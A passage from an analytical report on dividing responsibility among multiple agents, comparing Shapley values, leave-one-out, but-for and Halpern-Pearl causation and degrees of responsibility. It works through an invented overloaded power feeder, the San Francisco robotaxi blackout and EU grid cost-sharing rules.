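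Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list four properties, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole outcome.
- Symmetry: two agents that would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
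- Additivity: an agent's share of two outcomes combined is the sum of its shares of each. If the feeder overloads on Monday and Tuesday, a fleet's share of the two days' excess is its Monday share plus its Tuesday share.

### What "without the agent" means

All these figures depend on what replaces the actions of an agent treated as absent. *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) considers three substitutes: copying another agent's actions, acting at random and doing nothing. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) also allows an earlier version of the agent's controller.

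An idle charger has the same effect as an absent one, but an idle car may block a junction that an absent car would leave clear. If the baseline is an idle car, a Waymo car that waited at a dark signal during the San Francisco blackout would seem to have done no harm. A more informative baseline would be a default policy, such as treating the signal as a four-way stop without asking for confirmation. Comparing the car's actions with that policy would show how much the confirmation rule contributed to the delay.

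The analyst must also decide whether the other agents react to an agent's absence. Weinberg lets them adapt, using a model learned from past behaviour. On the feeder, this choice makes no difference, because B and C respond to the price and would have drawn the same power without A. On a national grid, where heavy charging raises the price, B and C might have charged more without A.

### Why the baseline is a normative choice

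Suppose that an absent fleet draws 2 MW instead of nothing, perhaps because every fleet needs that much to keep its emergency vehicles ready. Now A can overload the feeder even when it comes first, since 6 + 2 + 2 is 10 MW. The table gives the Shapley shares for this baseline, for an absent fleet that draws nothing, and for one that draws 1 MW, as each fleet does at the ordinary price:

| An absent fleet draws | A | B | C | A's share of the total |
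|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 2.17 MW | 1.67 MW | 1.17 MW | 43% |
| 1 MW | 2.50 MW | 1.50 MW | 1.00 MW | 50% |
| 2 MW | 3.17 MW | 1.17 MW | 0.67 MW | 63% |

A's share rises from 43 to 63 per cent, although the events of that evening are the same. Meter readings cannot show which row is right, because the choice of baseline is a normative judgement about what the fleets owed one another. A baseline of zero implies that a fleet must answer for every megawatt it draws, while a baseline of 2 MW implies that each fleet was entitled to that much and must answer only for the rest.

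A regulator who uses agent attribution should therefore declare the baseline, preferably before an incident. Otherwise A will argue for a baseline of zero and C for one of 2 MW, and both calculations will be correct. The regulator should also declare how it measures the outcome. If the outcome is whether the feeder trips, and absent fleets draw nothing, A's Shapley share is 67 per cent, while B and C get 17 per cent each. The smaller fleets' shares are equal because each can trip the feeder with A but not without it.

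### Measuring blame against the best possible behaviour

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) use a more demanding baseline, the best outcome the agents could have achieved together. They divide the gap between that and the actual outcome among the agents as blame. To work out an agent's share, they replace its behaviour with the best available, given what the others are doing. They show that with this baseline, the Shapley value can assign an agent more blame for behaving better.

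In an invented example, two delivery fleets, X and Y, share a narrow street. If both follow a one-way loop, they save 10 minutes. If Y ignores the loop, X saves nothing by following it. X can also take a side road, which saves 1 minute whatever Y does.

Suppose that Y ignores the loop. If X follows it anyway, the fleets miss out on saving 10 minutes, and X is blamed for only 0.5 of them. This is the average of the 1 minute X could have gained by switching to the side road and the 0 minutes it would have had left to correct if Y had cooperated. If X takes the side road instead, the fleets save 1 minute and miss out on 9. Neither could now improve the outcome alone, so each is blamed for half of the 9 minutes. Taking the side road therefore saves a minute but raises X's blame from 0.5 to 4.5.

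This is a serious defect in a score that companies might try to improve. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids it but leaves some of the blame unassigned. Leave-one-out never penalises such an improvement either, but it can assign too much blame in total, as on the feeder. It can also assign too little when only joint action would have helped, as in the side-road case, where it would assign none.

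Missing information is another source of unfairness. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an agent should not get more blame just because the analyst doesn't know exactly how it behaved. They call this Blackstone consistency, after Blackstone's maxim that it is better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. The principle would protect Spanish plant owners who had no fault recordings of the Iberian blackout. It would also give owners a reason not to keep recordings, so a regulator that adopts it needs a separate penalty for missing records.

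### Cost, sampling and grouping

Leave-one-out requires one extra calculation per agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts this with the exact Shapley value, which takes twice as much computation with every agent added. For n agents, the analyst needs the outcome for all 2ⁿ combinations, which is 8 for three fleets, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. For 1,000 cars, the number of combinations has 302 digits.

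Analysts therefore estimate the values from a random sample of groups. Heuillet and colleagues use a program that repeatedly picks a random group of agents and simulates the outcome with and without the agent being assessed, then averages the differences. With 1,000 samples for each of 1,000 cars, this takes two million simulations, or about 23 days at one second each.

Even that may be too few. Suppose that 1,000 identical chargers each draw 13 kW from the feeder, again totalling 13 MW. Each charger's true share of the excess is 5 kW, but in any single order, a charger adds either nothing or about 13 kW to the excess, depending on whether the feeder is already full. It takes about 16,000 samples per charger to reduce the typical error to 1 per cent of the charger's share.

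Grouping the cars is more practical, because an analyst who sorts them into ten groups by depot or software version can calculate exact values for the groups from 1,024 combinations. Weinberg expects that systems with ten or more agents may need such grouping or better sampling. Groups are often also more useful, since splitting a fleet's failure evenly among 1,000 cars assigns 0.1 per cent to each, which does not help engineers decide what to repair.

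However, the shares depend on how the agents are grouped. If B and C count as one agent with 7 MW, neither A nor the merged fleet can overload the feeder alone, so each gets a share of 2.5 MW. As separate agents, B and C had shares totaling 2.83 MW. A company could therefore lower its share by registering two fleets as one, so the regulator has to fix the groups as well as the baseline.

### What researchers have tested

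Researchers have tested these methods on simulated games, robots and language-model programs, mostly with only a few agents. None of the tests described here involved a real fleet or power grid.

Weinberg's program, MACIE, combines Shapley values with a causal model learned from past behaviour. Weinberg ran it on four simulated tasks, with two or three agents in each and 90 episodes in all. The baseline was an agent acting at random. In a navigation task, the more skilled of two agents correctly received the higher score, 5.33 against 4.87. The experiments took 3.18 seconds in total, but they are weak evidence that sampling would work for a large fleet, because the program drew 12 samples in the three-agent tasks, where there are only eight possible groups of agents.

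In the task most like a road system, three agents controlled traffic lights. All three received negative scores, which means that random timing would have reduced congestion more, but Weinberg's discussion describes the scores as positive. A city engineer would have to resolve that contradiction before acting on the scores, because a negative score is a reason to replace the controller.

Selmonaj and colleagues instead measure how an agent's actions affect its teammates' options. Their Intended Cooperation Values don't require a score for the joint outcome. In one example, two players must reach a target, and one player steps on a key that unlocks a path for the other. The player who stepped on the key gets credit for making the other more certain about where to go.

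The method was tested on simulated foraging, tag and football. In foraging, agents that made their teammates' next moves more certain also tended to improve the team's prospects. In tag, the pursuers did better by keeping their options open, so more certainty was not always good. This would also matter on a road, where a stalled robotaxi forces the cars behind it to wait. Their next move is then very certain, so a measure based on certainty alone could give the robotaxi credit.

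Much of the other research uses Shapley values to train agents, rewarding each one for its own contribution as well as the team's result. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides half of the team's reward equally and half by Shapley value. This method did better than the alternatives on 21 simulated tasks, most of them robot movements in which each joint or hand can be an agent. The largest task appears to have had ten agents.

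For two of the three sets of tasks, the listed settings use only two or three sampled groups per estimate. Estimates this rough can be good enough for training, because errors tend to cancel out over many thousands of updates, but they would be far too rough for dividing blame after one accident. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes existing Shapley-based methods as notoriously unstable in training too, because they must learn values for many groups, and proposes learning shares that satisfy the axioms directly.

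The label "Shapley" can also be misleading. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a language model to act as a planner and several workers that answer questions using online tools. The paper presents the Shapley formula but calculates each worker's credit by leave-one-out. The trained system averaged 32.56 on four sets of questions, compared with 30.81 for its strongest rival, and the proportion of harmful calls to workers fell from 5.48 to 4.40 per cent. Leave-one-out evidently works well enough for training, but a regulator who receives "Shapley-based" shares should check that they add up to the joint outcome.

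In one experiment, *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares a new method with exact Shapley values in a medical task. The three agents solve separate parts of the problem. Because their contributions do not interact, leave-one-out also gives the exact Shapley value. The feeder is a much harder test because no single fleet overloads it.

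### Fair shares and explanations

Even an exact Shapley value may fail to explain what happened. A household that reads "A: 2.17 MW" doesn't learn why three fleets started charging heavily on the same evening, because the low price is not among the agents. An analyst could add the price as a fourth contributor. If each fleet draws 1 MW at the ordinary price, and an absent fleet draws nothing, the price and A each get 1.5 MW, B gets 1.17 MW and C gets 0.83 MW. The price and A have equal shares because removing either one would have eliminated the whole excess. But the shares don't show that the price acted through all three fleets, which somebody redesigning the tariff needs to know.

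The averaging also describes events poorly, because the fleets responded to the same price at the same time, not one after another. Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their simulations, where Shapley values describe average contributions over many episodes and cannot explain a single episode or action. Chance events make one run hard to compare with another. This is not a problem for the feeder, whose load is a simple sum of metered amounts, but it is for traffic jams, where investigators usually have to explain one particular jam.

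*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values only when a team of language-model agents succeeds. When the team fails, the method looks for the first error and avoids penalising later agents that tried to repair it. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments. Looking for the first error is closer to what accident investigators do, but there is no error to find on the feeder because every controller followed its rule.

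The best defence of the Shapley value is that it was designed for sharing rather than explaining. Parties who must divide a cost or a duty can use its axioms to justify their shares to one another. Nobody pays twice for the same megawatt, and fleets with identical effects pay the same. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the orders the value averages over never occurred, because the averaging only prevents any fleet from gaining by being counted first.

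The feeder had no rule for dividing its 8 MW, and Shapley shares could provide one. With a baseline of zero, A would cut its charging by 2.17 MW, B by 1.67 and C by 1.17. That would leave them with 3.83, 2.33 and 1.83 MW, which the line can just carry. The same shares could divide the bill for a stronger line. If an upgrade to 13 MW cost £3 million, A would pay £1.3 million, B £1 million and C £0.7 million.

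Energy researchers have also used the Shapley value to train controllers. Wang's *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes an application to an energy network. Using the Shapley value to teach controllers to cooperate is easier to justify than using it to apportion blame among their owners, because engineers can test whether the trained controllers keep the network within its limits.

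However, a simpler rule may be enough for dividing the cuts among fleets. If every fleet on the feeder cut its charging by the same percentage, the cuts would be 2.31, 1.54 and 1.15 MW, which are close to the Shapley figures and much easier to explain to a fleet manager. The Shapley value is more useful where equal loads have unequal effects. For example, a charger at the far end of a line can lower the voltage more than an identical one near the transformer, but a rule based only on megawatts would assign both the same share.

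## Causes, counterfactuals and degrees of responsibility

A household that lost power when the feeder tripped may ask whether its power would have stayed on if fleet A had not been charging. Answering this yes-or-no question requires a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. A's Shapley share of 2.17 MW does not provide one.

### But-for causes

A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. To test the fleets, an analyst removes one at a time and leaves everything else as it was:

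| Fleet removed | Remaining load | Does the 8 MW feeder trip? | Is the fleet a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 MW | No | Yes |
| B | 9 MW | Yes | No |
| C | 10 MW | Yes | No |

Only A is a but-for cause. But B and C together drew 7 MW, and if neither had been charging, the load would have been 6 MW and the feeder would have held. Each fails the but-for test only because the other was also charging.

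The but-for test also fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause even though it plainly broke the bottle. Power grids have backups by design. If one switch cuts off a street, and a slower switch upstream would have done so a second later, the first switch is not a but-for cause of the outage.

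### Actual causes

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 to handle such cases. They updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it in 2015. In all three versions, the cause and the outcome must both have happened, and the cause must contain nothing superfluous. The outcome must also depend on the cause, either in the actual circumstances or under an imagined contingency. The versions differ in which contingencies an analyst may use.

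In the original version, the analyst may change other facts, provided the outcome would still happen with the candidate cause in place. To test B, the analyst supposes that C was not charging. A and B draw 10 MW, so the feeder still trips. Removing B as well leaves 6 MW, and the feeder does not trip. B is therefore an actual cause, and so is C by the same reasoning. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the outcome must also still happen if the analyst restores any intermediate step to what really happened. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so with that fact restored and Suzy's throw removed, the bottle would not break.

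In the 2015 version, the analyst may hold other facts as they were but may not change them. C was charging that evening, so the analyst can't suppose that it wasn't. B and C together then form one cause, and each is only part of it.

The original version can count an event as a cause even if it made no difference. Suppose an engineer writes a faulty software update that nobody installs, and a network fault then stops the cars. Writing the update is a cause under the original version, though not under the later ones, because it would have mattered if somebody had installed the update and the network had worked. Halpern makes the same point with a loaded gun that nobody fires. An investigator who calls something an actual cause should therefore say which version they are using.

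### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original 2001 definition into a matter of degree:

$$\text{degree of responsibility}=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If somebody wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner has a degree of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

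The trip already depends on A, so A's degree is 1. B and C each become critical once the other is absent, so each has a degree of 1/2. The three degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole. They also don't reflect size, since B and C have the same degree even though B drew a third more power.

The baseline matters here as much as it does for Shapley shares. If an absent fleet draws 2 MW instead of nothing, removing A leaves 9 MW and the feeder still trips. The feeder avoids tripping only if A and at least one other fleet are absent, so all three fleets have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

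Degrees of responsibility also shrink as the number of agents grows. If 1,000 identical chargers drew the 13 MW, an analyst would have to remove 384 of them before any of the others became critical. Each charger's degree would then be 1/385, which, like an equal Shapley share, would be of little help to an engineer.

The measure matches some of people's intuitions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the preprint of Tim Miller's survey, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how people assigned responsibility to individual players.

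Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility because blame depends on what the agent knew. An agent's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility it could have expected beforehand. Suppose a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots a prisoner, and only one of them has live bullets, but nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

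Suppose fleet A's managers thought there was a one-in-five chance that B and C would both charge heavily, and that otherwise neither would charge. A's degree of blame is then 0.2. A regulator could argue that a company following a widely shared price should expect its rivals to follow it too, which would push the figure towards 1. Chockler and Halpern allow for this argument, since the law may give more weight to what somebody should have known than to what they knew.

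### The price as a common cause

At the ordinary price each fleet draws 1 MW, so the load is 3 MW and the feeder does not trip. The low price is therefore a but-for cause of the trip, with a degree of responsibility of 1. The analyst can find this only by changing the price in the model, so that all three fleets respond at once, and not by dividing responsibility among the fleets.

Looking for shared causes matters more as the number of agents grows. With 1,000 small chargers responding to the same price, no single charger is a but-for cause, but the price is. Similarly, keeping one of the North American data centres connected in July 2024 would probably have made little difference, but changing their shared counting rule could have kept many of them connected.

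Changing the price in the model can also suggest a remedy. If the sender had offered the low price to A in one hour and to B and C in another, the load would have been exactly 8 MW in each hour, and the feeder would have held.

A also remains a but-for cause. The price, A's charging and the 8 MW limit were all necessary for the trip, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The measure cannot rank causes that were all necessary, and which one to change depends on cost and on who has the power to change it.

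### Testing the causes in San Francisco

The same tests could help explain the blackout of 20 December 2025, but an analyst must first choose which outcome to explain. The table uses the long waits for remote assistance at dark junctions after about 5 p.m. Explaining why one ambulance was delayed might involve different causes.

| Possible cause | Would the waits have happened without it? | Data that would decide |
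|---|---|---|
| The power cut | Almost certainly not, because the signals would have been working | Numbers of requests and stops on an ordinary Saturday |
| The rule that cars ask for confirmation | No, though some cars might have stopped for other reasons | Which stopped cars had an unanswered request, and what happened to cars that crossed without asking |
| The number of remote assistants | Unknown | Staff on shift, and the times when each request left the car, arrived, and got a reply |
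| Suspending service at 5:55 p.m. rather than 5 p.m. | Many probably would have | Each car's position and passengers at 5 p.m., trips begun after that, and how long cars took to park |

The power cut and the confirmation rule pass the but-for test for these waits. Staffing is harder to judge because poor connectivity may also have caused delays. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that the volume of requests had slowed replies, and more assistants would have shortened such a queue. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. LightSource's *wtf happened to waymo during the blackout* quotes a Waymo spokesperson who attributed some delays partly to the outage's "impact on local connectivity".

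Extra staff could not have answered requests that never reached them. A long delay between sending a request and its arrival would suggest a network problem, while a long delay between its arrival and an assistant opening it would suggest a staffing problem. If both problems were present and either alone would have caused a long wait, neither is a but-for cause of it, just as neither B nor C is a but-for cause of the trip.

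An earlier suspension would have prevented some new trips, but cars that stop taking passengers still have to drive somewhere, often past more dark signals. Most of the city's incident reports came after the suspension. An investigator would also ask what prompted the suspension. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* quotes the mayor as saying that he called Waymo's co-chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the road immediately, and that the company complied. If the call came before 5:55 p.m., it could be one of the causes.

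San Francisco cannot settle these questions alone because, as SFMTA acknowledged, the city's records do not give a full picture of how the cars affected emergency response. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. A quick reply to the car behind would not have helped until the car in front moved, so testing each car alone could miss the effect of faster replies to both.

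### Replaying decisions that follow one another

When agents react to each other, changing one decision changes later ones. Analysts can represent this with a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each agent acts on what it observes and how those actions change the situation. The equations include noise terms for everything the model leaves out, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. A counterfactual test then has five steps:

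1. Infer from the record which noise values fit what happened.
2. Change one action or rule, for example by letting one car cross without asking.
3. Replay events from that moment with the same noise, and let the other agents react.
4. Compare the result with what really happened.
5. Undo the change before testing another.

Making one change at a time isolates the effect of each change, but it misses causes that can substitute for each other, because removing only one leaves the outcome the same. To find those causes, analysts must test combinations of changes, and the number of combinations quickly grows too large to test them all. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates computing time on the most promising combinations.

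Agents' reactions to one another also create problems for definitions of causation. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine, even though the assassin would actually have switched to the water.

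Their own definition excludes the bodyguard's choice, because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim. It also counts an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined world. They tested the definitions on a simulated card game with 12 actions. In most games, at least two actions failed this information condition under the 2015 definition, and at least three did under the but-for definition. Correcting the problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the method. Most games had at least 13 actual causes, which is more than the number of actions.

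*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of an action's effect passes through other agents. In its simulation of sepsis care, an AI suggests treatments and a clinician can override them. A different suggestion might seem better only because the clinician would have reacted differently to it.

The same method could measure how much of the effect of one car's request passed through the remote assistants in San Francisco. The analyst would first work out how the assistants would have acted if the car had crossed without asking, then replay the real evening, in which the car did ask, with the assistants acting as in the imagined case. The difference between this replay and what really happened is the part of the effect that passed through the assistants. In the researchers' simulations, a large part of an action's effect often passed through other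 agents.

Their follow-up, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), splits an action's total effect into parts. In one simulated treatment that failed, overriding the AI's recommendation at step 10 would have had an estimated 82 per cent chance of leading to success. About 46 per cent of this effect came through later decisions by the AI and the clinician, and 54 per cent through the patient's condition. The method uses the Shapley value to divide the 46 per cent share between the AI and the clinician. An investigator could ask for a similar split between the assistants' later actions and the build-up of traffic, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on a real fleet.

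### Causal explanations for automated driving

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes CEMA, a program that explains one vehicle's decisions to a passenger. CEMA goes back to a moment before the decision, simulates 100 ways events could have continued, and then looks for features that tend to accompany the decision, such as another vehicle slowing down.

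In four simulated driving scenarios, CEMA identified causes that agreed with experts' explanations. It still did so with many more vehicles, including in a version of one scenario with 20 vehicles and 180 features. In a survey of 200 people, its explanations scored at least as high on average as highly rated explanations written by other people. Participants who had seen explanations also trusted automated vehicles slightly more, but greater trust is not evidence that an explanation is correct. A correlation across simulated futures is also weaker evidence of a cause than changing one thing and replaying the rest.

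*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, which comes closer to a but-for test. A language model sends queries to a driving simulator over several rounds. It can remove or add a vehicle, or simulate what would have happened if a vehicle had turned at a certain moment. It then writes an explanation based on the results.

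The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios of up to five vehicles. Ratings of the explanations' correctness rose by at least 7.7 per cent with every model, and accuracy in predicting a vehicle's goal rose by 23 per cent with four of them. Another language model made the ratings and predictions, so the results don't show whether people would understand the vehicles better. The queries also change one vehicle at a time, so to investigate a failure like San Francisco's, AXIS would need a query that changes a rule for every car.

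Language models can also search the logs of failed language-model agent teams for the agent and step at fault. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when several steps pass the counterfactual test, the benchmark keeps the earliest. *ReCast* (2026) describes a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, built by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping only those that then failed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that it is easier to score well on finding the right agent than on finding the right step. With two agents taking 20 turns each, a random guess finds the right agent half the time but the right step only once in 40. These benchmarks assume that each run has one decisive error, but the feeder example has none.

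### How far to trust the simulator

These results are only as good as the simulator, and even a simulator that predicts perfectly on average can give the wrong counterfactual. Suppose half the cars that ask for confirmation get stuck, and so do half the cars that don't ask. In one model, some junctions are blocked whatever a car does. In another, every car that got stuck after asking would have got through without asking, and every car that got through after asking would otherwise have got stuck. Both models fit the data equally well, but for the cars that asked and got stuck, asking was a but-for cause only in the second model.

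Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between such models by assuming "noise monotonicity", which roughly means that changing an action cannot reverse which cases turn out better or worse. The assumption is often plausible, but it cannot be proved from records of what happened, so an analyst should report whether the answer changes under other reasonable assumptions.

Some answers are robust to errors in the predictions or measurements behind them. When Gyevnar and colleagues made CEMA's predictions of other vehicles less accurate, its estimates of what mattered changed little. On the feeder, A would remain a but-for cause even if the true loads were 14 per cent higher than the meters showed, and B would still fail the test if they were 10 per cent lower. The result for the price is even more robust, because the feeder would hold at the ordinary price even if the fleets drew twice their recorded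 3 MW.

Before changing anything in the simulation, investigators can also check whether it reproduces the real event. If a simulation of San Francisco doesn't produce the surge at 5 p.m., they can't use it to judge staffing. They can also compare real events. Waymo has since changed when its cars ask for confirmation, so the next large outage could provide evidence about the old rule, although the traffic will be different.

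### Causal and legal responsibility

Fleet A was a but-for cause of the trip but may have broken no rule. Conversely, suppose B breached a legal duty to delay its charging that evening. The feeder would have tripped anyway, because A and C would have drawn 9 MW without B. The degrees of responsibility do not capture this distinction between causing the trip and breaching a duty. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to an agent, both of which matter for moral judgement.

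Traffic rules often assign blame without simulating a counterfactual. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, includes a minimum distance to the vehicle in front. In a simplified example, two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second. The car in front can brake to a stop in 15 metres. The car behind needs 37.5 metres, including one second to react, so it must stay at least 22.5 metres back. If it follows more closely and hits the car in front, it is to blame, even if the crash would not have happened had the front car not braked suddenly.

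Such rules are quick to apply and need only speeds and positions. They work less well for fleet failures, because a hundred cars can each obey the rules for stopping and keeping their distance and together still block a city's junctions. Blaming somebody for that requires a rule about the fleet, such as a duty to plan for a surge in requests.

Courts need more than proof of causation to assign liability. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger explain in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers* that a claim against a producer generally requires proof that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A claim against a user generally requires fault or a breach of duty that caused the harm. In several countries, however, users of motor vehicles can be liable without fault, so the claimant has to prove only harm and causation.

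A court must decide whether the breach "materially contributed" to the harm. That wording may cover contributors such as B and C more readily than a strict but-for test. Courts may also want the failure rate of the whole fleet and records of what the company told users and regulators. Buiten and colleagues warn that current counterfactual explanation methods do not reliably distinguish causation from correlation, so an expert witness should be ready to show how a simulation was built and tested.

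They also argue that a court may not always need to know exactly what happened inside a system. The court can instead ask whether the producer tested the system adequately for the conditions it would meet, and how the producer dealt with unpredictable behaviour. For the household on the feeder, the decisive evidence might be an email showing that somebody knew about the 8 MW limit and sent all three fleets the low price anyway.

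## Which attribution method meets which requirement

Suppose a regulator asks the companies on the invented feeder for "an attribution" of the trip. Fleet A could reply that the low price accounts for 4 of the 5 MW its controller added that evening. Fleet B could reply that it was not a but-for cause, and fleet C that its Shapley share of the overload is only 1.17 MW. All three replies would be correct and would favor the company giving them. To get a useful answer, the regulator has to decide what it needs to know before anyone chooses a method.

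### Why the requirement should select the method

The argument has three premises:

1. A requirement to explain specifies a question, an audience, a deadline and a standard of proof.
2. Attribution methods answer different questions.
3. A correct answer to one question does not satisfy a requirement that poses another.

If all three hold, the requirement should select the method, and a method's popularity or benchmark score cannot.

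Consistent with the first premise, *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a member of a target group understand something in a particular context and for a particular goal. Goals differ between projects. In Ward's example in *Interpretability requirements*, one project may have to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another cannot tolerate any accident and needs to predict what its system will do.

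Real rules are often vaguer than this. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis that found the EU's AI Act too abstract to yield specific measures of explainability. Article 13, for example, specifies an audience and a purpose but no deadline or standard of proof. Someone has to set both before choosing a method. If the regulator doesn't, the company will set them by picking whichever method it likes.

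Sarpong and Commey support the second premise for input attribution. They trace the common failures to people using a method for something it cannot do, such as predicting what would happen if an input changed. The third premise is hard to dispute but easy to forget, because a result can look precise even when it answers the wrong question.

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) try to select methods by score. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, and weighted the ratings by how strongly each part of the Act requires those properties. SHAP scored highest overall for all three sets of provisions, between 0.76 and 0.84 out of 1.

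Before scoring the methods, the researchers excluded those that didn't fit the provision. A method that can explain only past decisions, for instance, couldn't be used for documentation that a provider must write before selling a system. This selection by requirement is the most convincing part of the exercise. But all ten methods explain a single model, so none can establish whether the feeder would have held without fleet B. The researchers had also narrowed the field by popularity, concentrating on methods that appeared in at least ten of 30 surveys. They warn that the scores are not proof of compliance.

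A method's popularity among researchers is weak evidence that it helps anyone. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that almost no papers in the field test their explanations on people. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) presented several methods to legal scholars and could not conclude that any of them complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

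Benchmarks become useful once the requirement has narrowed the choice of attribution method. For example, if two programs estimate the same Shapley value from the same baseline, the regulator should prefer the more accurate one.

### Six needs and the methods that suit them

| Need | Question | Time allowed | Data needed | Suitable method | Error from using the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
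| Operator's confirmation | Is this action safe to approve now? | Seconds to minutes | Current state, forecast, simulated effect of the action | Predicted consequences, with a warning of what would make the action fail | Input attribution names the data behind the advice but not whether the line will hold. |
| Fleet incident report | What happened, to how many vehicles, and what did they have in common? | Days to weeks | Synchronised logs, software versions, requests, staffing, fleet-wide instructions | Timeline, counts, and a comparison of affected and unaffected vehicles | Explaining one car at a time makes a shared failure look like many isolated ones. |
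| Root-cause inquiry | Which changes would have prevented it? | Months | Records from every owner, settings, a simulation that reproduces the event | Counterfactual tests of single factors, combinations and common causes | Shapley shares for the agents leave out the price or rule that moved them all. |
| Sharing of costs or duties | How much should each party pay or cut? | Weeks, under a rule agreed beforehand | Metered contributions, an agreed baseline and grouping | Shapley value, or a simpler proportional rule | A but-for test charges A for everything and B and C for nothing. |
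| Debugging of one controller | Which data led to this decision? | Hours to days | The controller, its version and its inputs | Input attribution, followed by direct tests | Agent attribution gives the fleet's share of the harm but not the faulty input. |
| Approval before deployment | How will the system behave in conditions it has not yet met, and in large numbers? | Months | Test results, fleet size, staffing, operating limits | Safety case with tests and simulations of the whole fleet | Attributions of past decisions can miss rare behaviour and reveal nothing about scale. |

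Only two of these needs, cost sharing and debugging, require dividing something into shares. An official who asks for percentages for the other four will probably get them, but will then have to work out what they mean.

The deadline can rule out an otherwise suitable method, but companies can often do the slow work in advance. The feeder's operator could simulate every combination of fleets in the afternoon, so that an engineer could look up in a few seconds that evening which postponement would keep the feeder from tripping.

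The standard of proof matters as much as the deadline. An engineer can act on a doubtful attribution because the next test will expose a mistake, but a company that has paid a fine may need years in court to recover the money. An attribution produced for debugging therefore needs further checks before it is used as evidence for a penalty.

### Do any rules name a method?

California's rules for automated vehicles, NHTSA's crash order and the AI Act do not prescribe an attribution method. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, comes closer in Order No. 2023, which requires grid companies to divide the cost of network upgrades among new generators based on how much each contributes to the need for them. But FERC declined to define a specific way of measuring those contributions, according to the law firm VNF.

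The EU has gone further by naming an attribution method. When a line is about to overload, grid operators may pay some power plants to produce less and others to produce more, or arrange a trade in the opposite direction across a border. ACER's *Decision No 11/2026* (2026), adopted on 21 July, sets out how operators in the EU's "Core" region share the cost and specifies power flow colouring as the attribution method. The region covers 16 grid operators in 13 countries (ACER, 2026).

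EU electricity law supplies the question: how much do trades inside one market zone contribute to congestion between zones? The operators of the zones that create these flows must pay, apart from an exempt amount. Two methods competed to answer this:

- Full line decomposition pairs every place that feeds in power with every place that takes it out, giving more weight to pairs that are electrically close. It considers the borders between zones only at the end.
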